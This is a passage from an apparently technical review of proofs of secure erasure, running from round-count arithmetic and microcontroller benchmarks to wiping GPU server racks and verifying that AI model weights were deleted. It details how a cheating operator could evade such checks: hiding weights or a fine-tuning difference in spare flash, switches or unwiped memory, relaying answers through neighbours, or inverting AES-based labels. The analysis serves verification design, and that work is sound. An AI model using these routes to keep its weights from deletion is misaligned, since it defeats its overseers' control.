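|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 | 132 |
| 6% | 112 | 224 |
| 5% | 135 | 270 |
| 1% | 688 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 6,905 | 13,809 |

Making p a thousand times smaller only doubles the number of rounds, but making f ten times smaller takes about ten times as many. A verifier can therefore become more certain of catching a large retained fraction with relatively few extra rounds, but needs many more to look for a small one.

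The rule doesn't include the size of the memory, but memory size still matters if the verifier is worried about a program of a certain size. A 6 KB program takes up 6 per cent of a 100 KB memory, so the verifier needs 112 rounds. In a 1 MB memory, the same program takes up less than 0.6 per cent, and the verifier needs 1,176 rounds.

The example by Bursuc and colleagues also uses 112 rounds. It assumes the same 6 KB and 100 KB but subtracts only 5 KB when calculating M, the space left for the cheater's answers. This mismatch appears in both the conference paper and the extended version. The 112 rounds are correct for 6 KB, but 5 KB would take 135. A verifier who ran 112 rounds to catch 5 KB would miss it about 3 times in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

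### Where the rule is too optimistic

The rule describes a cheater that drops whole blocks of the fill. The proven bounds cover cleverer strategies too, so they demand somewhat more rounds. The 71 rounds that Gil-Pons and colleagues used in their experiments are an example. They don't show the calculation, but the number follows from the bound for a fill sent by the verifier if the blocks have 256 bits:

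1. A memory of 8 KB has 65,536 bits, or 256 blocks.
2. A cheater that keeps 10 per cent holds back 6,554 bits.
3. The bound deducts one bit for every block and one whole block, then adds one bit. This leaves 6,043 bits, or 23.6 blocks, which the bound rounds up to 24.
4. For nearly every fill, the cheater therefore gets at least 24 of the 256 questions wrong, or 9.375 per cent.
5. Putting 9.375 per cent into the rule as f gives 70.2, so the verifier needs 71 rounds.

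The same calculation gives 71 rounds for 2 KB and 4 KB, the other sizes in the experiments. It also reproduces another published figure, that three rounds are enough to guarantee the erasure of 1/32 of the memory, whereas the simple rule would give two.

The gap grows as f shrinks. With 256-bit blocks, the deduction of one bit per block is about 0.4 per cent of the memory. To catch a cheater that keeps 1 per cent of a large memory, the bound requires about 1,130 rounds instead of 688. For a cheater that keeps 0.1 per cent, the deduction is larger than the amount kept, and only the weaker bound applies, which guarantees a single wrong answer. On a device with 128 KB, the verifier would need more than 28,000 rounds to prove that this cheater has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. Longer blocks reduce the deduction. With 512-byte blocks, about 9,100 rounds are enough to catch the same cheater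 on a large memory, though each reply takes longer to send.

If the device computes the fill from a graph, the rule is nearly right for cheaters that never guess. For 8 KB and a retained fraction of 10 per cent, 68 rounds are enough. Against general cheaters, the proof requires 95 rounds if the device can compute one hash per round, and 174 rounds if it can compute 255 hashes, the most that the large graph allows at this size. The experiments used 71 rounds for the graph protocols as well, so the 90 per cent guarantee is proven for those protocols only against cheaters that never guess.

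### Seven protocols on three microcontrollers

Nobody had compared erasure protocols on the same hardware until 2025, when Gil-Pons and colleagues implemented seven of them on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers, the F5529, FR5994 and CC2652. A laptop about one metre away acted as the verifier, connected to the devices by Bluetooth. Gil-Pons and colleagues left out SPEED, because its memory isolation technique is neither open source nor fully specified, and Trujillo-Rasua's protocol, because its symbolic description omits details such as the number of rounds.

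They also tried six implementations of hash functions, because most of the protocols use hashing to produce the fill. The two slower devices erased 2 KB each. The CC2652, which has the fastest processor and a built-in circuit for the hash function SHA-256, erased up to 8 KB. The table gives the total time in seconds with the fastest hash function for each protocol and device.

| Protocol | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB | Share erased | Formal proof | Needs isolation |
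|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent fill with MAC (2010) | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.2 | All | No | Yes |
| Sent fill with XOR (2015) | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 | All | No | Yes |
| Quadratic graph (2010) | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 | All | Yes | Yes |
| Quasilinear graph (2014) | 16.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 1/32 | Yes | Yes |
| Timed, sent fill (2024) | 6.8 | 6.8 | 29.7 | 90% | Yes | No |
| Timed, large graph (2024) | 31.1 | 13.3 | 8.7 | 90% | Yes | No |
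| Timed, small graphs (2024) | 18.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 90% | Yes | No |

Surprisingly, the quadratic protocol by Dziembowski and colleagues was among the fastest on the CC2652 and beat the other graph protocols on the two slower devices. Its work grows with the square of the memory size, but 2 KB holds only 64 labels of 256 bits. A pyramid of that size takes 2,080 hashes, compared with 2,936 for copies of the small graph and 5,758 for the large graph. These counts match the measurements well. On the F5529, with the hash function BLAKE3, filling the memory took 9.9, 13.6 and 26.3 seconds respectively, which is a little under 5 milliseconds per hash in each case.

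At 8 KB, the pyramid already takes almost three times as many hashes as the small graphs. The quadratic protocol still finished sooner because its proof took only 0.2 seconds, while the other protocol's timed rounds took 6.6 seconds. The quadratic protocol doesn't need timed rounds because it assumes the device is isolated and can't get help from a distant accomplice.

The advantage wouldn't last on a larger memory. At the CC2652's speed of about 52 microseconds per hash, a pyramid for 32 KB would take about 27 seconds, while the small graphs would take about 9 seconds, including the 71 timed rounds. Gil-Pons and colleagues didn't measure the memory size at which the quadratic protocol becomes slower than each of the others, and they say this needs further experiments.

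### Why no protocol won everywhere

The ranking depends mainly on whether a device hashes or receives data faster. The CC2652 hashes quickly, but its Bluetooth link was slow. The 2010 protocol with a MAC took 23.2 seconds to erase 8 KB, or about 350 bytes per second. Gil-Pons and colleagues attribute the slow link to the chip's newer Bluetooth version, in which every message passes through several layers of software. The other two devices used a simpler Bluetooth module and hashed far more slowly, so they could receive the fill faster than they could compute it.

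This also explains why the XOR protocol by Karame and Li did no better than the MAC it was supposed to improve on. It saves computation, but communication took up most of the time.

From these results, Gil-Pons and colleagues mostly recommend the quadratic protocol for small memories. For a large memory and a high level of security, they recommend sending the fill if the link is fast and using the small graphs if it is slow. The advice for large memories is an extrapolation, since no device erased more than 8 KB. They also count the quadratic protocol as highly secure, although it can't resist a distant attacker. A verifier who can't isolate the device would therefore have to choose one of the three timed protocols.

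The choice of hash function mattered more than the choice between some of the protocols. On the FR5994, the large-graph protocol took 223.4 seconds with the slowest function, Ascon, which NIST had selected for small devices. It took 13.3 seconds with the fastest, an unpublished function that uses the chip's encryption circuit. Gil-Pons and colleagues warn that nobody has analysed this function thoroughly, and they included it only to see how much such a circuit could help. With BLAKE3, the four graph protocols took between 15.7 and 48.7 seconds on this device, so the times in the table are too favourable for real use.

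A fast function may also need a large program, which the fill can't overwrite while the program is running. On the F5529, BLAKE3 took up 22,796 bytes, about 16 per cent of the chip's total memory, which is more than the 10 per cent that the 71 rounds leave unproven. SHA-256 took up only 2,254 bytes, but the large-graph protocol took 52.9 seconds with it, compared with 31.1 seconds with BLAKE3. A verifier may do better to use the slower function unless the program sits in memory that malware can't change.

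### What the experiments leave untested

Each program in these experiments reserved an array of fixed size and filled only that, not the device's whole memory. Even in the largest test, the array took up less than 2 per cent of the CC2652's 440 KB, and the share was below 1.5 per cent on the other two chips. The "90%" in the table therefore means 90 per cent of the array, and malware anywhere else on the chip would have survived.

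Gil-Pons and colleagues chose this design so that the same code would run on every device. A larger array risked overwriting memory that the running program needed. They describe the implementations as "limited to performance testing" and say that real use would require a separate version for each type of device.

The experiments also did not test resistance to a distant accomplice. For the large graph on the CC2652, the total time was 8.7 seconds, including 2.1 seconds to fill the memory. The 71 timed rounds therefore took 6.6 seconds, or about 93 milliseconds each. The same subtraction gives 66 to 68 milliseconds per round on the two slower devices. These times are close to the 78 milliseconds that Bursuc and colleagues estimated for Bluetooth.

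An honest CC2652 would need a time limit of 93 milliseconds, which is long enough for an accomplice to answer from almost 14,000 kilometres away, more than the diameter of the Earth. Even with the faster devices, an accomplice could answer in time from about 10,000 kilometres away. Over such a link, the three timed protocols need isolation as much as the older ones do.

The long rounds also undermine the graph protocols by giving a cheater time to recompute missing labels. At 52 microseconds per hash, the CC2652 could compute about 1,800 hashes in 93 milliseconds. The proof for the large graph at 8 KB allows at most 255, and the proof for the small graphs allows 15. In the version with small graphs, 734 hashes are enough to answer without storing any of the fill, and a cheater would have time for them even if the radio used up half of each round.

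Gil-Pons and colleagues report no time limit for the replies and no attempts to cheat, so none of this contradicts their measurements. But it does affect their overall verdict that the protocol with small graphs is the only one that doesn't do poorly on any of their criteria. One of those criteria is working without isolation, and the protocol does that only with a much faster link than the one they used.

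At 93 milliseconds each, 688 rounds would take about a minute and 6,905 rounds nearly 11 minutes. Gil-Pons and colleagues consider hundreds of rounds inefficient, which is reasonable for a sensor with only 8 KB to erase, but an operator who tests a device once before reselling it might not mind the wait.

### Reading a failed run

In the timed protocols, a single wrong or late reply fails the run, but it doesn't prove that the prover cheated. A memory cell may be faulty, interference may have changed a message, or the device may have been slow to respond.

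The kind of error gives some indication of the cause:

- If a cheater has dropped a block and guesses it, about half of the bits in its reply will be wrong. One or two wrong bits are more typical of noise or a bad memory cell. But a cheater could also drop a couple of bits from every block, so the verifier can't dismiss such errors.
- If the device computes the fill from a graph, an early error spreads to the labels that depend on it. An honest device may then give wrong answers to a large share of the questions, perhaps nearly all of them.
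- A correct but late reply may come from a slow link, from an accomplice, or from a device that had to recompute the label.

A second run with a new fill can distinguish some of these cases. A faulty memory cell should cause errors at the same position again, while interference should cause them at random positions. But a cheater can choose which blocks to drop, so may imitate either pattern.

Repeating the test also gives a cheater another chance to pass. If the verifier allows three attempts and accepts the first success, a cheater with a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each run has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of passing overall. The verifier should fix the number of attempts in advance and choose p accordingly.

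The verifier should count a missing reply as a wrong one. If it treated the loss as a technical problem and asked a different question, a cheater could always pass by staying silent whenever it was asked for a block it had dropped. Repeating the same question would give the accomplice time to supply the block.

An honest device is more likely to fail as the number of rounds grows. If it gives a wrong or late reply once in 1,000 rounds, it will fail a test of 66 rounds about 6 per cent of the time. It will almost never get through 6,905 rounds without an error.

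The verifier can allow for this by tolerating a fixed number of errors and adding rounds to compensate. With independent questions, a cheater that keeps 10 per cent of the memory has a chance of less than 1 in 1,000 of making at most one error in 89 rounds. The honest device in the example would fail this test about 0.4 per cent of the time, so tolerating one error and adding 23 rounds would eliminate most false alarms. The verifier has to set the tolerance before the run, since otherwise it could excuse however many errors occurred.

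### Reading a passed run

A pass limits how much the prover is likely to have kept, but the limit is never zero. After r rounds without an error, the verifier can turn the rule around and calculate

f = 1 − p^(1/r).

A cheater that kept more than this fraction f would have passed with probability less than p. For 71 rounds and p = 1 in 1,000, the simple rule gives f = 9.3 per cent. If the verifier accepts p = 5 per cent, the same run gives f = 4.1 per cent.

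The same 71 rounds are weak evidence against a cheater that keeps very little. One that keeps 1 per cent of the memory passes about 49 per cent of the time, and one that keeps 0.1 per cent passes about 93 per cent. Whether this matters depends on what would fit in that space. On an 8 KB device, 1 per cent is only 82 bytes, but on a machine with a very large memory it could hold a complete program or a small AI model.

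The chance that a device which passed is still hiding something depends on how common cheating is, so it is not the same as p. Suppose an operator tests 10,000 sensors and any infected sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. If 100 of them are infected, the operator can expect about 9,900 clean sensors and only 0.1 infected ones to pass, so a sensor that passes is almost certainly clean. If all 10,000 are infected, about 10 will pass, all of them infected.

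## Wiping an AI server

The microcontrollers in the 2025 experiments erased at most 8 KB each. samdorey estimates that a rack of Nvidia's GB200 servers, which contains 72 GPUs (the processors that run AI models), has about 500 TB to erase, roughly 60 billion times as much. Ordinary software can't fill all of that space.

### Where a server stores data

| Memory | Normal use | Obstacle to filling it |
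|---|---|---|
| Registers and caches | Numbers a processor is working on, copies of recently used data | The erasure program needs the registers, and the processor decides what goes into the caches |
| GPU memory (HBM) | Model weights, temporary results | The GPU's driver needs some of it |
| Main memory (DRAM) | Programs and their data | The operating system needs some of it and controls access to the rest |
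| Solid-state drives | Files, saved models | Writing is slow, and the server can't address the spare area |
| Network cards and switches | Data in transit, settings | They run their own software |

Disks make up most of the 500 TB total. The forum post *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* puts the GPU memory of a GB200 rack at 14 TB, less than 3 per cent of that total.

The experiments that samdorey reports cover main memory, GPU memory and disks. How to wipe network switches is still an open question. For memory on the processor chips, Cankaya points to two related projects. SAGE runs a checksum program that occupies all of a GPU's registers, so any other data has to sit in the slower GPU memory. MULTIPASS uses a calculation that forces extra data off the chip. Both detect cheating by the small delay it causes, so the timing device has to be very close to the processor.

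### What software can't reach

Programs on a server use virtual memory. The operating system gives each program a range of addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations one block (or page) at a time. When main memory is full, the operating system moves some pages to disk and brings them back when a program needs them. If a program writes 130 GiB of fill, part of it may therefore end up on disk while older data stays in main memory.

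The special file /dev/mem gives Linux programs direct access to physical memory. Most standard versions of Linux disable it because malware could use it to change the operating system, so samdorey suggests building a version that allows it. Even then, Linux may pause the erasure program, move its pages to disk, or kill it to free memory. The program can avoid this by running in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can stop Linux from moving pages to disk. But if the program takes all the memory, the operating system crashes.

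Some memory therefore has to stay unfilled. To keep this part small, the prover starts the server with a minimal operating system that contains only what the wipe needs, and installs the full system afterwards. The verifier doesn't have to trust the minimal system, because the challenges test what is in memory, not which program put it there. But the verifier can't count the unfilled part as erased, because a cheater can keep old data in it.

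Flash drives are also hard to wipe because they contain more storage than the server can access, and the drive's controller decides where each write goes. Overwriting a file can therefore leave the old copy on the chips, as Diesburg and colleagues found. AryaOS's *Zeroize (secure sanitize)*, the manual for an erasure tool, describes overwriting free space on flash as a best effort. It recommends cryptographic erasure or destroying the drive when a guarantee is needed. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Data Destruction Media Sterilization and Sanitization* (2025), a forensic guide, also ranks physical destruction above repeated overwriting.

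If a drive sold as 1 TB contains 1 TiB of flash, its spare area is about 100 GB, which adds up to about 1.5 TB across 15 TB of such drives. An honest server can't write to this area directly, but a prover that has replaced the controller's software could hide data there and still pass every challenge. Cankaya lists leftover flash capacity as an open research question.

### Filling everything at the same time

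A device tested one half at a time can move its old data from one half to the other. A server can do the same between two disks or between a disk and main memory, and a rack can do it between two trays, the flat server units that slide into the rack. Because the verifier may be unable to observe traffic between trays, samdorey requires the prover to wipe all the data across the system simultaneously.

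The slowest component therefore determines how long the server is out of use. If main memory is full after half an hour but the disks take a day, the verifier can't finish testing the memory and release it early. The verifier can begin the challenges only when every component is full, and it has to pick locations at random from all of them.

The fill also has to differ from tray to tray. If two trays computed the same labels from the same seed, one of them could keep its old data and get every answer from the other. Adding each tray's number to the seed prevents this.

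### A first test on a Raspberry Pi

The Amodo team first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, with 2 GB of memory and an attached solid-state drive. The computer loaded a minimal operating system with no display driver over the network. The erasure program ran in the kernel and used the same graph and hash code as the verifier's program, so that both computed the same labels.

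The program wiped more than 1,900 MB of the main memory and the whole addressable drive. At most about 150 MB of main memory, or 7 per cent, was left unwiped. According to samdorey, the hardest part was keeping track of which memory the program could safely overwrite. Mistakes made the operating system crash or end the program.

The first version was slow. The team then had several processor cores work on different parts of the graph, used instructions that perform the same operation on several numbers at once, and reduced the use of working memory. To save memory, the program writes a node's number and its list of predecessors in the place where the node's label will go. It then computes the label from this information and writes the label over it.

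### From 61 hours to 43 minutes

The next tests used a server with a 32-core AMD EPYC 9335 processor and Nvidia H200 NVL GPUs. The team chose to compute the fill from a seed, using the graph by Bursuc and colleagues. This graph requires many hashes of short inputs, so the team timed several hash functions on inputs of 56 to 192 bytes. BLAKE3 was the only sensible choice for the GPU. On the main processor, Dual-AES-PRF was among the fastest, at 40.9 million hashes per second, because the processor has special instructions for the AES cipher.

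The graph makes the prover compute many labels that it later discards. For 130 GiB of main memory and labels of 32 bytes, the prover has to store about 4.4 billion labels. With one large graph, it has to compute about 9.1 trillion, or some 2,100 for each label stored. (This agrees with the formula for 2^32 labels, which fill 128 GiB.) At the measured speed, the calculation takes

9.1 × 10^12 / (40.9 × 10^6) ≈ 222,000 seconds,

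or nearly 62 hours. samdorey gives 61.

According to the published correction, the original post underestimated the work because its calculation partly ignored the requirement to store only labels that are slow to recompute. Storing every computed label would make the wipe look hundreds of times faster, but it would leave many labels that a cheater could restore with a few hashes.

To save time, the team split the memory into chunks and used a separate, smaller graph for each, as in the lighter protocol by Bursuc and colleagues. Smaller graphs have shorter paths, which limit the time a reply may take. samdorey assumes a time limit of 1 millisecond, in which the tested processor can compute 40,900 hashes. Each chunk of main memory therefore stores 65,536 labels, the next power of two, and takes up 2 MiB. For GPU memory, the team used chunks of 32,768 labels.

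The smaller graphs need about 550 hashes per stored label, which is a quarter of the work, but at the same speed filling the 130 GiB would still take about 16 hours. Most of the improvement must come from working on many chunks at once. If 32 processor threads each reached 40.9 million hashes per second, they would fill the memory in about half an hour.

After testing the chunked version on the H200 server, samdorey scaled the results to the memory of one GB200 tray and estimated a time of 2,565 seconds (43 minutes), excluding the disks. The estimate is rough because it applies speeds measured on the H200 server to a machine with different processors. It also excludes the time for the challenges.

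### Slow disks

The team then filled a 1 TB drive with hashes. The drive initially reached its advertised speed of 4,000 MB per second, but slowed to between 70 and 180 MiB per second after about 12 GiB. Such drives use a small part of their flash as a fast cache, and the rest is slower, according to samdorey. Writing the full terabyte took about 1 hour and 35 minutes.

At this speed, 15 TB takes about 24 hours if the server writes to one drive after another, which is the basis for samdorey's estimate of over 24 hours for a GB200 system. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of drive. A server that could sustain the 4,000 MB per second advertised for the tested drive would fill 15 TB in just over an hour. Fifteen 1 TB drives as slow as the tested one would take about an hour and a half if the server wrote to them in parallel. samdorey plans to test parallel writing and suggests wiping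 only part of each system at a time.

The figures from these experiments therefore have very different foundations:

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| More than 1,900 MB of 2 GB wiped | Measured on a Raspberry Pi 5 |
| 40.9 million hashes per second | Measured on the H200 server |
| 1 hour 35 minutes for 1 TB of disk | Measured on one drive |
| 61 hours for 130 GiB with one graph | Calculated from the measured hash speed |
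| 43 minutes for a GB200 tray without disks | Extrapolated from tests on the H200 server |
| Over 24 hours for 15 TB of disk | Extrapolated from one drive |
| 1 millisecond per reply | Assumed |
| Less than 1 GiB left unwiped | Expected after further work |

It might be simpler to take the disks out of the trays. The servers would load their models over the network from separate storage, and the verifier would record that traffic like any other. This would require changes to the data centre, but it would avoid the problem of spare flash and cut the wipe from a day to less than an hour. samdorey raises the idea as a question for future work.

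If the server has no disks, the verifier could also cut the power, since main memory and GPU memory lose their contents without it. However, the verifier would have to be sure that no battery kept a chip running and that the prover hadn't hidden any flash storage. Data can also survive in memory for a short time after the power goes off.

### Sending the fill over a fast network

samdorey decided against sending the fill because 500 TB would take two to three hours over a link of 400 gigabits per second. The arithmetic is right: such a link carries 50 GB per second, so 500 TB takes 10,000 seconds. But the disks in the experiment took much longer than that to write, so the network wouldn't be the bottleneck.

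Sending the fill looks even better for a rack without disks. At 50 GB per second, filling the 14 TB of GPU memory that Nesov gives would take less than five minutes. If main memory brought the total to 30 TB, the whole rack would take ten minutes over a single link, compared with the 43 minutes estimated for computing the fill. Cankaya more cautiously expects either method to take tens of minutes for the volatile memory of a group of servers.

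The verifier would need equipment that can generate random data at this speed, but it wouldn't have to store the data. It could use a cipher to generate the data from a secret key, then recompute only the blocks it asks about. The prover never learns the key, so it can't recompute a missing block, however fast it is. The time limit would then only have to rule out help from other machines.

### Neighbouring machines and the time limit

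samdorey calls 1 millisecond a safe overestimate of the round-trip time, because reading from memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and fast network switches add only microseconds. It is safe for choosing the size of the graph, since a cheater with less time can compute fewer hashes. But it isn't a safe limit for the replies themselves, because it gives any machine in the same data centre time to supply the answer.

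According to Cankaya, a processor can read another server's memory over a fast network in about 1 to 2 microseconds, so a neighbouring server could carry out hundreds of such reads within the time limit. Reading local memory takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds. A verifier with a precise clock close to the server might be able to tell local reads from remote ones, because the delay on a well-tuned network connection varies by only tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds. But Cankaya doesn't know of anyone who has demonstrated this over a network.

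Timing can't show whether a reply came from a server's own disk or from a neighbour's main memory. The fastest drive that Cankaya mentions takes 3 microseconds on average for a small read, which is longer than it takes to read a neighbour's memory. Any time limit long enough for the server to read its own disk is therefore also long enough for a neighbour to reply.

The verifier therefore has to disconnect the neighbours or wipe them at the same time. Disconnecting them is awkward within a GB200 rack. Lockwood describes four cable cartridges at the back that link the server trays to the switches between the GPUs. It seems more practical to wipe the whole rack at once and disconnect it from everything except the verifier. The trays can still exchange data, but none has room to store another's fill.

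The switches also matter, because a switch with a few gigabytes of unwiped memory could hold old data for a tray during the challenges and return it afterwards. Until someone works out how to wipe the switches, the verifier has to either count their memory as space where a cheater could hide data or restart them under supervision.

### A cheater with faster hardware

For main memory, a cheater has to compute a path of 65,536 hashes, and the tested processor can compute 40,900 within a millisecond. Hardware 1.6 times as fast could therefore finish in time. This margin is thin against a state or a large company, which could install a newer processor or a special circuit for AES.

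samdorey expects the use of different functions to provide some protection. The GPU is slow at the AES-based function for main memory, while the main processor is slow at BLAKE3, so neither is much use for recomputing the other's labels. But this doesn't protect against added hardware.

A shorter time limit would help more and would also reduce the work for an honest prover. For each time limit, the table shows how many hashes the tested processor can compute and a path length that leaves a margin of at least 1.6.

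| Time limit | Hashes within the limit | Path length | Hashes per stored label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 40,900 | 65,536 | 550 |
| 100 microseconds | 4,090 | 8,192 | 370 |
| 10 microseconds | 409 | 1,024 | 226 |

With a limit of 10 microseconds, the prover would need less than half as many hashes as with 1 millisecond. Alternatively, the verifier could keep the longer paths, so that a cheater would need hardware 160 times as fast as the tested processor. But an honest server would have to reply within 10 microseconds every time, and the experiments haven't tested whether it can. Slow disks would need a longer limit and larger chunks.

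### Is AES with a known key good enough?

The proof by Bursuc and colleagues assumes that the hash function is a random oracle. samdorey accepts that Dual-AES-PRF isn't a cryptographic hash function, but argues that it meets this requirement.

That doesn't follow from the security of AES. The function is pseudo-random, meaning its outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know the key. But the prover in this protocol needs the key to compute the labels, and anyone with the key can run AES backwards.

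A simplified example shows why this matters. Dual-AES-PRF builds on CBC-MAC, which encrypts the first block of the input, combines the result with the next block by XOR, encrypts again, and continues in this way to the end. Suppose each label is one block long and node v has the predecessors u and x. If E stands for encryption with the known key, then

l(v) = E(E(E(v) ⊕ l(u)) ⊕ l(x))

where ⊕ means XOR. If D stands for decryption, a cheater that has l(v) and l(u) can calculate

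l(x) = D(l(v)) ⊕ E(E(v) ⊕ l(u)).

The cheater can restore l(x) in three steps from a later label in the graph, even if the path leading to x has 65,536 nodes. The proof doesn't account for this shortcut because it assumes a random oracle, which can't be run backwards.

The actual labels are twice as long as one CBC-MAC output, which suggests that the function combines two of them. If each uses a different key and covers the whole input, this simple calculation no longer works, because the unknown label has to be consistent with both outputs. The example therefore isn't an attack on Amodo's system, but it shows that the function needs its own security analysis, which the post doesn't provide. SipHash, the other fast function in the tests, is also meant to be used with a secret key.

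The verifier could avoid the problem by using BLAKE3 for main memory as well, though this would make the wipe slower. Alternatively, each AES step could combine its input with its output, as in standard methods for building hash functions from ciphers, so that a cheater can't simply decrypt the result. The problem doesn't occur if the verifier sends the fill, because it can keep its AES key secret.

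### Finding a trillion-parameter model

Suppose the prover wants to keep a model with a trillion weights, each stored in 4 bits. The model takes up 0.5 TB, or 0.1 per cent of a 500 TB rack. By the usual rule for the number of rounds, the verifier needs 6,905 challenges to limit the prover's chance of escaping detection to 1 in 1,000. At a millisecond each, the challenges take about seven seconds.

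The prover can't improve its chances of escaping detection by spreading the model across the rack. If it keeps the whole model on one tray, a challenge to that tray is more likely to hit a missing block, but only some of the challenges go there. In a diskless rack with 30 TB of memory, the same model would take up 1.7 per cent of the memory, and the verifier would need only 411 challenges.

The verifier also has to compute the right answers. For each challenge to main memory, it must rebuild one chunk, which takes about 36 million hashes. If every chunk were this size, computing 6,905 answers would take about 1 hour 40 minutes at the tested speed, or less with several processors. samdorey suggests computing them during the wipe or in advance.

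The figure of 6,905 applies to a cheater that drops whole labels. For a cheater that may also guess, with 500 TB of 256-bit labels and 40,900 hashes per round, the general proof by Bursuc and colleagues gives no guarantee if the cheater keeps less than about 23 per cent of the memory, or 115 TB. No known attack exploits this gap, but a state that wants a complete proof would have reason to prefer a fill sent by the verifier. If that fill consists of truly random 512-byte blocks, about 9,100 challenges are enough for a proof that covers every cheating strategy.

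### Smaller remnants

A prover may not need to keep the whole model. It could compress the weights further and accept some loss of quality, or keep a smaller model trained to imitate the large one. The table shows how many challenges the verifier would need for smaller files on a 500 TB rack, again with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the prover escapes detection.

| What the prover keeps | Size | Challenges | Time at 1 ms each |
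|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights at 4 bits | 500 GB | 6,905 | 7 seconds |
| The same model, compressed another tenfold | 50 GB | 69,075 | 69 seconds |
| 13 billion weights at 4 bits | 6.5 GB | 531,000 | 9 minutes |
| A fine-tuning difference | 1 GB | 3.5 million | 58 minutes |

Even the last row is feasible for the server, but the verifier would have to compute more than 100 trillion hashes to check the answers. That would take about 35 days at the tested speed, so the verifier would need many processors. It would also have to tolerate some late replies.

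A fine-tuning difference is the change that further training makes to an existing model. Developers can often store it compactly as the product of two narrow tables of numbers. Suppose a model consists of square tables with 16,384 rows and columns, or about 268 million weights each. If two tables of 16,384 by 16 numbers describe the change to each square table, the difference has 524,288 numbers per square table, or 1/512 of the original. For a model with a trillion weights, the difference has about 2 billion numbers, which take up slightly less than 1 GB at 4 bits each.

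The difference is useless without the original model, but the prover may be allowed to load that model again after the wipe. It could then add the difference and continue with the forbidden version.

samdorey expects to reduce the memory that the wipe can't reach to less than 1 GiB in total. This is about 1/500 of the trillion-parameter model, so the whole model wouldn't fit. But the fine-tuning difference in the example just would, and no number of challenges could reveal it there, because the verifier doesn't test that memory. If each of a rack's 18 trays needed its own gigabyte for an operating system, the total would be 18 GiB, enough for a model with about 38 billion weights at 4 bits.

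The verifier could reduce this space by also asking for parts of the minimal operating system, whose contents it knows. A cheater could compress the system, but would gain only the space that saved. Some memory would still change too quickly to test.

If a rack keeps its disks, however, spare flash can hide far more data. In the earlier example, the 1.5 TB of spare area on each tray would hold three copies of the trillion-parameter model.

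## From a wiped machine to a deleted model

A memory wipe shows that one machine no longer holds a model's weights. The conclusion that the model is gone needs three premises:

1. This machine held the weights.
2. The operator has wiped the machine.
3. No copy of the weights left the machine before the wipe.

A proof of secure erasure is evidence only that the operator has wiped the machine, not that the machine ever held the model's weights. The verifier can check that the weights are there shortly before the wipe by asking for random parts of the model, as in Cankaya's memory challenges, and comparing them with hashes that the operator supplied earlier.

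The no-copy premise is much harder to support, and its wording is still too weak. If the server loaded the weights from a storage system, that system may still hold the original, even though nothing ever left the server. "The machine" must therefore mean every computer and drive that has held the weights since training began, and "copy" must include compressed versions and anything else from which the operator could restore the model.

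More challenges can't make up for doubts about copies. Suppose the verifier estimates a 0.1 per cent chance that the weights survived the wipe and a 5 per cent chance that a copy left the machine earlier. If the two are independent, there is about a 5.1 per cent chance that the model still exists somewhere. Cutting the first chance tenfold would reduce the total only to about 5.0 per cent.

### Why no ordinary protocol can rule out a copy

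Two operators could have identical servers while only one has a copy of the weights on a drive in a safe. That operator can follow any instructions from the verifier and send the same replies as the other, because the drive plays no part in the exchange. The verifier therefore has to accept both or reject both.

A proof of secure erasure avoids this problem only for copies inside the tested device, because they take up room that the fill needs.

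Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare deleting data with returning a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had the key can't get at its contents later. Returning an encrypted file doesn't prove this, because the recipient may have kept an identical copy.

### What quantum certified deletion proves

Quantum information behaves more like the safe, since nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Broadbent and Islam use this property to build an encryption scheme in which the recipient can prove that it has given up any chance of reading a message.

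The scheme uses qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. The sender can encode a bit in a qubit in either of two ways, called bases. Measuring the qubit in the same basis gives the bit, while measuring it in the other gives a random result and destroys the bit. Leaving out the correction of transmission errors, the scheme works as follows:

1. The sender encodes random bits in qubits and chooses the basis for each at random. The bits in one basis, r, will hide the message. The bits in the other basis are for checking.
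2. The sender computes msg ⊕ H(r) ⊕ u, where H is a hash function, u is a fresh random string and ⊕ means XOR. It sends the result with the qubits, but keeps the key, which includes u and the list of bases.
3. To delete the message, the recipient measures every qubit in the checking basis and returns the results. These are ordinary bits and serve as the certificate of deletion.
4. The sender compares the results for the checking bits with its own record.

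The recipient doesn't know which qubits are for checking, so to be sure of passing it has to measure them all in the checking basis. This destroys the bits that hide the message. If it measured them all in the other basis, it would keep those bits but have to guess every checking bit, and with 100 checking bits its chance of passing would be 1 in 2^100.

The proof has to cover cleverer measurements too. It relies on an uncertainty relation, which, without a small allowance for error, is

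H_min(X | E) + H_max(Z | Z') ≥ n

where:

- n is the number of qubits.
- X is what the sender would get by measuring them in the basis that hides the message.
- E is everything the recipient keeps.
- Z and Z' are the sender's and recipient's results in the checking basis.

The first term measures how hard it is to guess X from E. The second is roughly the number of bits needed to correct Z' to Z. If the certificate is nearly right, the second term is small, so the first has to be close to n. The recipient then knows almost nothing about X and can't read the message even if it gets the key afterwards.

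The recipient must not get the key until after deletion, because with the key it could read the message without disturbing the qubits and then produce a valid certificate. An operator that runs a model is in much the same position as a recipient that already has the key, because it needs the weights in readable form. It also holds them as ordinary bits, which it can copy freely.

Broadbent and Islam leave computing on such encrypted data to future work. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) extends the idea to several other kinds of encryption by splitting the secret into two shares, one carried by qubits and the other protected by the existing scheme. But the guarantee still applies only to data the recipient received in quantum form, so nobody can add it later to weights on a server's disks.

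### Records of network traffic

No protocol can prove that no other copy of the weights exists, so the verifier needs evidence about how the weights could have left. One source of this evidence is a record of all network traffic.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) designs a gateway for the links between an AI data centre and the outside world. The gateway builds on the network taps in Cankaya's earlier proposal, which send the verifier only hashes of the traffic. It also overwrites the parts of each message that the operator could otherwise choose freely, and sends messages on a fixed schedule.

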